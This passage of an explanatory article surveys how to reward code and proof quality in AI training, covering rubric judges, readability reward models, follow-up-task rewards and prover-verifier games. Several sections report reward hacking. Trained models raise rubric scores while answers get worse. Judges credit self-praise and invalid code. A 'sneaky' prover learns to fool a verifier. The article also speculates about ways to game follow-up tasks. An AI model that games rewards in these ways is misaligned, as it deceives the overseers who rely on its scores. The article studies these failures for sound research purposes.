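`std::cerr` is the C++ name for standard error, so both versions print the same text in the same place. If the maintainers later change `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the first version will send the whole warning there, but the second will send only one line and leave the other on the screen. Somebody will then have to find and repair every long warning in the project.

A reviewer can distinguish these patches, but tests of the program's current output can't. Opus 4.8's version fails a blocking criterion, so it scores zero. That score is reasonable for judging whether a maintainer would merge the patch as it stands. It would be a harsh training reward, because a patch that needs a small repair would get no more than an empty one.

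### What the scores show

In June, Opus 4.8 scored highest on all three of FrontierCode's task sets, with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. On those 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%, and Kimi K2.6, the best open model, 3.8%.

Cognition later released version 1.1. It gives zero to any run that unfairly looks up the solution on the internet, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from June. The public leaderboard has since moved to a harder version, which Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced on 27 October with these results:

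| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

SWE-2, one of Cognition's own models, came third on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0. It may have been better suited to the old tasks, but Kimi K3 lost slightly more points, so the drop may only reflect the harder tasks. Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the agent should fix both.

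In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers found cases the original had missed. Expert rubrics can therefore be stricter than the projects they come from. This fits METR's earlier finding that maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes their own projects had merged.

### Rubrics as training rewards

FrontierCode's 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of work. Training needs many more tasks, so developers have models write the rubrics as well as grade with them.

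In *PrismaCoder*, Sun, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a model's rubric-based grades to train on code that draws charts, web pages and other images. They kept about 5,000 tasks for reinforcement learning in each of three formats. At 40 hours per task, people would have needed 600,000 hours to write the rubrics. Instead, one model writes a rubric for each task and a different model grades with it, so that the grader doesn't repeat the rubric writer's biases. Programs that don't run receive a reward of zero.

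One of their examples shows why separate criteria help. A generated web page had a footer that covered another section and cut off a button. A judge that gave only an overall mark rated the page 78 out of 100, higher than about four fifths of the other pages. When judged on separate criteria, the code passed all five code criteria, but the image of the page met only one of the five visual criteria and scored 0.18.

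The trained PrismaCoder models outperform earlier open models by a wide margin. They also learned from two million examples that the rubrics helped filter, so the reward doesn't account for all of the improvement. The benchmarks test whether the code produces the right image, not whether a person could maintain it.

In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), Yao, Zeng and colleagues trained coding agents with rubrics that grade unfinished attempts. A stronger model wrote the rubrics after comparing earlier attempts that had passed and failed the tests. Agents trained this way solved 51.6% of the held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.7% for agents trained on test results from complete attempts, and their training used about half as much text. The gain is small, and the tests that measured it cannot detect poor design. The rubrics also focus on how the agent works, such as whether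 it finds the relevant code and checks its edits.

Some rubrics come closer to judging design. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) has a model write criteria for each repair. These can specify which functions should change and which properties should stay the same. Such a criterion could penalise an agent for copying a function it should have edited. It could also penalise a good solution that the rubric writer hadn't thought of, which is why FrontierCode tests its rubrics on alternative solutions.

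### A reward model for readable code

A reward model learns from examples of better and worse outputs to give each output a single score. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained such models for code on more than 350,000 pairs covering correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability.

Many of the pairs show a file before and after a commit. To find commits that made code more readable, the researchers searched public projects and kept changes that several language models agreed had a single purpose. The projects had merged these changes and not reverted them, so each pair reflects a decision by people who knew the code.

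The training uses a standard formula that converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. If the model scores the newer version 2.0 and the older one 0.5, the difference of 1.5 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.82 that the newer version is better. Training adjusts the scores to bring this probability closer to 1.

On about 1,500 test pairs for readability and maintainability, the largest Themis model, with 32 billion parameters, picked the preferred version 87.6% of the time. The best existing reward model in the comparison, Athene-RM-70B, scored 75.5%. AceCodeRM-32B, which specialises in code, scored 46.4%, slightly worse than guessing.

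A version with 8 billion parameters, trained on the correctness pairs alone, recognised the more correct program in 90.3% of pairs but the more readable one in only 62.3%. Training on the full set of pairs raised its accuracy on readability to 86.1%. This is good evidence that a model doesn't learn to recognise readable code just by learning to recognise working code.

Themis had an advantage in this comparison because most of the test pairs came from the same kind of search as its training pairs, although from different projects and later years. The labels are also correct only if the later version is better. Recognising an improvement a person made is easier than accurately scoring the output of a model that is being trained to raise that score.

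A harder test used pairs of correct and incorrect programs, with changes designed to fool a judge. The largest Themis model still chose correctly in 81% to 83% of these pairs. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, chose correctly in 50% to 53%, although it had beaten every existing model on readability. A small judge would take little compute to run in training and would seem accurate on ordinary examples, but a model that learns by trial and error would probably find its weaknesses.

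These evaluations involve choosing between finished programs. The next step would be to train a code-writing model with Themis as part of the reward, then have maintainers compare its code with code from a model rewarded only for passing tests.

### Grading the clarity of proofs

A rubric for proofs could make passing Lean's check the blocking criterion and have the judge score clarity. For the theorem that 6 divides n³ − n, the weighted criteria might be that the proof states its main idea, uses every claim it introduces and avoids repeating arguments. A program can check for unused claims, but a reader has to judge whether the proof states its main idea.

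Researchers have so far used model judges mostly to evaluate the clarity of proofs, rather than to reward it in training. The judge that Fu and colleagues used to score refactored Lean proofs agreed with human reviewers on 21 of 28 problems. With so few problems, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57%, which is little better than chance, to 87%, which would make the judge a useful reward.

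Random mistakes by the judge would do little harm in training, but predictable ones could. If the judge gave credit for explanations wherever they appear, a prover could write a comment about three consecutive numbers above a call to `decide`. Lean ignores comments, so it would accept the proof, and the judge might reward an idea the proof never uses. Requiring the judge to find the idea in the Lean code itself would make this trick harder.

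Proofs written in ordinary language are riskier to train on, because no checker guarantees that they are correct. A proof that reads smoothly but skips the hard step might seem clearer to a judge than one that includes it. Even a reliable judge would need a rubric that describes what mathematicians want, and explicit criteria capture only part of their preferences.

### Length, polish and self-praise

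A rubric can favour long answers even if the judge makes no mistakes. If every criterion rewards something the answer contains, adding text can raise the score but never lower it. A coding rubric with points for documentation, error handling and tests gives an agent no reason to leave anything out.

Evidence also suggests that judges favour length. Kadam cites an analysis of training from human feedback that found most of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. Subtracting points for unnecessary code would help, as would limiting patch size as FrontierCode does. But Cognition uses FrontierCode's limits only for evaluation, so they are not evidence of how such limits would work in training.

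A judge can also give high scores to answers that assert their own correctness, as *OPD Before RL* (2026) found. In code, such an assertion might be a comment claiming that a function handles every edge case. The paper's remedy was to regrade suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion, and to check the quotes. This can't confirm that an answer contains nothing superfluous, because a quote only shows that something is present.

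Code can look right and still not run. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, generated new answers from two small trained models and found that more than 60% were not valid Python, usually because of a stray or mismatched closing bracket. A much larger judge model still accepted 60.6% of the invalid answers from one of them. With 128 attempts at each problem, the judge approved at least one answer to 96.4% of problems, while the tests passed at least one for only 28.3%. (The gap is probably too large, because some prompts didn't give the function name that the tests expected.)

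The result shows that a judge can miss damage to a model's output. It doesn't show that the judge caused the damage, because one of the damaged models had been trained on a judge's verdicts and the other on tests, and Fetanat couldn't determine the cause. Requiring valid syntax as well as the judge's approval cut the 96.4% to 66.5%. Checking syntax takes almost no compute, and tests would catch many of the remaining errors.

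### Disagreement, wording and ties

How well model judges agree with people depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between model and human scores on one dataset, compared with 0.34 for the best traditional measure. The review attributes this result to the judges' ability to tell whether two pieces of code mean the same thing, which is different from judging design. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) calls such results promising but argues that they don't prove models can safely replace human reviewers.

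Yao, Zeng and colleagues found that their rubric rewards and the tests agreed on which of two attempts was better only 60% to 65% of the time. The model that wrote the rubrics usually chose sensible criteria but often gave too much weight to minor ones. Fitting the weights to known test results raised agreement from 66.4% to 72.9% on 3,410 new pairs. If developers had enough verdicts from maintainers, they could fit the weights to those in the same way.

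The judge's accuracy also depends on how its instructions are worded. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš's 8-billion-parameter model picked the more readable program in 82.5% of pairs when the prompt listed all five kinds of quality, and in 86.1% when it covered only readability. Asking about one quality at a time is an easy improvement, although it takes more calls to the judge.

Checklists often produce ties. At one point during training in *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of groups. Those groups gave the model nothing to learn from, just as when every attempt passes a test suite. Yao, Zeng and colleagues found a similar problem with an earlier method, Agentic Rubrics, when it chose among a Qwen model's attempts at software repairs. Several attempts tied for the top score on 88.8% of tasks, and the chosen attempts passed the tests 65.6% of the time, barely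 more than the 64.5% for random choices.

The paper's own method writes extra criteria to separate tied attempts. With one setting, it reduced ties for the top score to 13.6% of tasks, and the attempts it chose passed 71.4% of the time. Other changes, including guidance drawn from past tasks, contributed to this improvement. Extra criteria help in judging code quality only if they identify differences that matter to a maintainer.

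### When the score rises and the answer gets worse

The clearest failures of rubric training come from medicine. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training models to answer clinical questions raised their coverage of the rubric by five percentage points, but their score for appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. Two other model judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. One preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs, and the other in nearly all of them.

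Training a model on a rubric can still make its answers worse, even with a strong judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a medical model with a strong judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The rubric left out qualities such as precision, relevance and conciseness, so a judge could apply it correctly and still reward worse answers.

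The judges in both experiments were models, and patients or doctors might have disagreed with them. For code, the closest human evidence comes from Kadam's training on analyser reports, which raised one model's score from a model judge without significantly changing its human ratings. This is a warning about relying on judges to measure progress. It doesn't show a model learning to exploit a judge, because the judge wasn't part of the reward.

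Developers can check during training whether the judge is overrating answers. *Rubric Dropout* describes grading the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from a different family. If the training judge credits nine of ten criteria and the stronger one accepts only six of those nine, the training judge has overrated the answer on three criteria. A growing gap between the judges is a reason to stop training. But two judges that use the same incomplete rubric can miss the same fault, so at least one should also compare answers without the rubric.

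*Rubric Dropout* also proposes randomly removing some criteria at every step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This makes it harder for the model to specialise in a few easy criteria, but it can't protect a quality that none of the criteria cover.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that a rubric's total score can rise while the scores for some qualities fall. Their method compares answers separately on each quality, to keep the qualities that are easiest to improve from dominating. It also uses overall preferences between answers to discover qualities the rubric left out. They report steadier improvement in chat, science and medicine, but did not test the method on code or proofs.

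*RubricArmor* (2026) automates the kind of rubric repair that FrontierCode does by hand. Before training starts, it fixes the rubric using answers written to exploit the rubric's weaknesses. This repair could have caught a loophole in the receipts rubric, under which a patch can score 1 if it reuses `format_price` but also adds ten unnecessary functions.

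## Can later usefulness be the reward?

Length, analyser reports and rubric scores all judge an output as soon as the model has finished it. This suggests an argument that training can never reward quality:

1. Whether a proof or program is good depends on the future, when people read it, reuse it and change it.
2. Training needs a reward now.
3. A model can satisfy anything computable now without producing the quality.

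The first premise is only partly true. A claim that a proof never uses is clutter for any reader, and a developer can penalise it without predicting anything. But the premise holds for many design decisions. For example, the right choice between one price function and two depends on the shop's plans.

A developer could reject the second premise and wait to see how people use the output, though this is slow.

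The third premise is too strong. Wrong programs can pass a test suite, so the same reasoning would imply that training can't reward correctness. Yet training on tests has made models much better at writing working programs. A reward only has to make good work the easiest way to get a high score most of the time.

The main reply also challenges the third premise, by testing a sample of later uses when the reward is given. Another agent gets the finished code and has to make a change, or a weaker reader gets half a proof and has to complete it, and the model's score depends on how well they do. To score well with poor code, the model would have to make several changes easy without knowing them in advance, while leaving the code hard to change in general.

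### Handing the code to another agent

Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, built a benchmark on this idea, LibraryDesignBench. An agent designs a library, which is code for other programs to use, from a description of what it must do. The description leaves the functions and structure open. Three weaker models then write programs with the library. There are 15 libraries to design and 242 programs to write, of which the designer sees two or three per library in advance. Each program gets a score:

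score = (share of tests passed)² × simplicity

Simplicity compares the program's size and complexity with those of an expert's version, on a scale where 1 is as simple as the expert's. A program that passes 90% of its tests and is twice as large and complex scores 0.9² × 0.5 ≈ 0.41. These are some of the averages, with scores and simplicity multiplied by 100:

| Who designed the library | Score | Tests passed | Simplicity | Cost per program |
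|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 | $0.17 |
| People (established libraries) | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 | $0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 85.7% | 58.7 | $0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% | 42.0 | $0.18 |
| No library | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 | $0.10 |

A reward based on follow-up tasks should measure the size and complexity of the new code, as well as whether the task succeeds and what it costs. Scoring only success and cost would have failed here, because the share of tests passed hardly varied and the programs cost least to write with no library at all, probably in part because the models then had no documentation to read. The good and bad libraries differed mainly in how much code the models had to add.

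Follow-up tasks can also expose faults that nobody thought to list. Users of a library that reads command-line options would reasonably expect it to accept abbreviations such as `--verb` for `--verbose`. The library's description didn't mention abbreviations, and 24 of the 33 agent-written versions didn't easily support them. Those versions scored 16.7 points lower than the others on programs that needed abbreviations.

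In SlopCodeBench, agents extend their own programs, so the benchmark could also supply follow-up tasks. Orlanski and colleagues use the scores to compare models, not to train them.

### Cost, noise and credit

Suppose a developer gives each output five follow-up tasks at $1 each. A training run of 100,000 samples then costs an extra 100,000 × 5 × $1 = $500,000. If only 40% of the samples pass their tests and the developer skips the rest, the extra cost falls to $200,000. At LibraryDesignBench's typical price of about 17 cents per program, follow-up tasks for all 100,000 samples would cost about $85,000, but realistic changes to a large project would cost more. Training may also have to wait for the results, and LibraryDesignBench allows up to an hour per program.

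Five tasks give a noisy score. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of changes to a clean program and 70% of changes to a messy one. With five independent changes to each, the messy program gets the higher score 23% of the time and ties 27% of the time. These errors are random, so they mainly increase the number of samples training needs to learn the same preference. LibraryDesignBench narrowed its margin of error to about one point by collecting 2,178 programs for each designer, far more than a developer could practically collect for each output in training.

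A follow-up task can also fail because the agent doing it is weak. Using the established libraries, the model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 27.8 at low reasoning effort and 45.5 at high effort, a difference as large as the gap between the best and worst designers. To control for this, a developer can have the same agent make the same changes to every output in a group, and reward only the differences in the resulting scores. Assigning credit is harder over a long series of changes, because if the fifth change fails, the fault may lie in the first version or in something the follow-up agent added later.

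### Reasoning that a weaker model can follow

For proofs, the follow-up task can be to check or continue the argument. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a smaller model could check. When they rewarded only correct answers, the solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was correct.

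In the new method, a small verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model then tries to convince the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier trains on these solutions as well, and the cycle repeats.

In the helpful role, a solution that the verifier scores above the group average gains the difference if it is correct and loses the difference if it is wrong. Any other solution gets −1. Suppose four solutions score 2, 1, −1 and −2 relative to the average, and the first and third are correct. Their rewards are 2, −1, −1 and −1. The third solution is correct, but it gets the same reward as the wrong ones because the verifier scored it below average.

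Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. This is good evidence that writing for a weaker model can help human readers, at least on easy problems. But people were judging whether a solution was right, which is different from learning why the result is true.

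The gain in clarity came with a loss of accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the 2024 model solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for a single model trained in much the same way as the 2024 one. Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test the solutions on people. Their method would suit formal proofs well, since Lean can check the rewritten version.

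In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) reward a model when another model can finish its reasoning. They cut each solution off at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and give the first part to a smaller model. If the smaller model reaches the right answer, the original model gets 1 point, compared with 0.1 for getting the answer right itself. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 14.8% with this reward and 11.6% after ordinary training. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, it was 77.0% and 76.2%. The reward therefore needn't reduce accuracy, but these results don't show whether the reasoning became clearer to people.

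Accurate models don't necessarily write reasoning that other models can use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave parts of 84,396 solutions by 12 models to two weaker models. Partial solutions from more accurate models tended to help the weaker models slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. The rankings were largely the same for both weaker models.

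All four studies used reasoning in ordinary language. A Lean version could remove the second half of a proof and have a weaker prover complete it, but the weaker prover's access to strong tactics would have to be limited. Otherwise it might finish with `omega` without using the first half.

### Lemmas that later proofs use

A lemma's later usefulness is easier to define. In the earlier example of a lemma shared by ten theorems, a reward based on all ten proofs could credit the lemma with the 260 tokens it saves. Counting tokens saved is safer than counting citations, because a model could get many citations for a trivial lemma that saves nothing.

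Claims of reuse need checking. LEGO-Prover, an earlier system, stored lemmas for later proofs to use, and it seemed to solve more problems as a result. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) found only one lemma in its published results that appeared word for word in two solutions. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, ran the system again with newer models. In 189 successful attempts with GPT-4o-mini, no lemma appeared word for word in more than one solution. LEGO-Prover also used about six times as much computing power per attempt as a simpler method, and its advantage disappeared when both used the same amount.

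*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had more success by choosing which lemmas to keep based on how often they are used in proofs. The system proves theorems, groups similar intermediate results and writes more general lemmas to cover each group. When its library is full, it discards the least used lemmas. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it solved 104 of 154 new inequality problems, compared with 55 without a library.

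On these problems, proofs used 35 of the library's 41 lemmas, 93 times in total. In number theory, they used only 29 of 75, 37 times in total, so most of those 29 helped with just one new theorem. DreamProver selects lemmas based on reuse and doesn't train the underlying model, but its results suggest that reuse could work as a reward in subjects where the same ideas recur.

A good lemma gets no reuse reward if later provers can't find it. *ProofEvolve* (2026) gave a model examples from a library of 5,546 of its own earlier proofs. Choosing relevant examples raised the share of new theorems it solved from 49.5% to 53.4%, while random examples from the same library gave 49.6%. A reuse reward therefore depends partly on the search tool, so developers should keep the tool fixed when they compare lemmas.

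### Writing for the test

Researchers have already seen a model overfit to its reader. In a variant of the 2024 experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the model only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was right. They kept training until the model's accuracy fell below 20%, then trained a new verifier on the results. The model generally took longer to exploit later verifiers. A coding agent that has to complete a change is probably harder to fool, because tests check its work.

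Training on follow-up tasks might make a model overfit to those tasks, though this is still conjecture. If every follow-up to the shop's code added a currency, a model might learn to write code that makes adding currencies easy and neglects everything else. Choosing changes at random from a large pool, after the model has submitted its code, would make this harder. But the model might then learn to fill its code with settings nobody needs, to cover as many changes as possible. Measuring the size of the original program as well would discourage that.

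Similarly, a model rewarded for partial solutions that help another model could state the answer in its first line. Lee and colleagues don't report this happening, but their reward doesn't prevent it. To control for this in their measurements, Roytburg and colleagues repeat the comparison using only the text before the correct answer first appears. A training reward could use the same cutoff.

When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that people didn't need to understand its library and asked it to design for other models, its score rose from 44.1 to 46.4. The same prompt also told it to write example programs first and test the library on other agents, so these steps may explain the gain. The experiment shows that a model can follow an instruction to disregard human readers and still score higher, but it is conjecture that training would teach a model to disregard them. Nobody tested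 whether the new libraries were harder for people to read.

Using several follow-up models helps only in part. LibraryDesignBench used three from different developers. They agreed on the three best designers and the worst, and none favoured its own developer's models. But all three might work well with interfaces that people find baffling. That may be acceptable for code that only agents will maintain, but not for a proof meant for human understanding, so a reward for clear proofs needs regular checks with human readers.

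### Waiting for real use

Judging code by its real use avoids artificial follow-up tasks, but the results arrive late. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the software company Tessl, sorts feedback on coding agents by how long it takes to arrive. Tests take seconds to minutes, and reviews take minutes to hours. Reverted changes, incidents and customer complaints take days to weeks, and it is often unclear which change caused them. These times are the company's general estimates, not measurements, and a bad design may take much longer to cause trouble.

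Reverts are also so rare, as Microsoft's figures showed, that almost every output would get the same reward. When a revert does happen, it may reflect a change of plan rather than poor quality.

Gorinova and colleagues suggest using slow signals to decide which faster ones to trust. A developer could use follow-up tasks to score a few thousand merged changes, record how much work each change causes over the next six months, and keep the kinds of task whose scores best predict that work. Training can then use the faster scores, and the six-month wait affects only how often the developer can update the reward.
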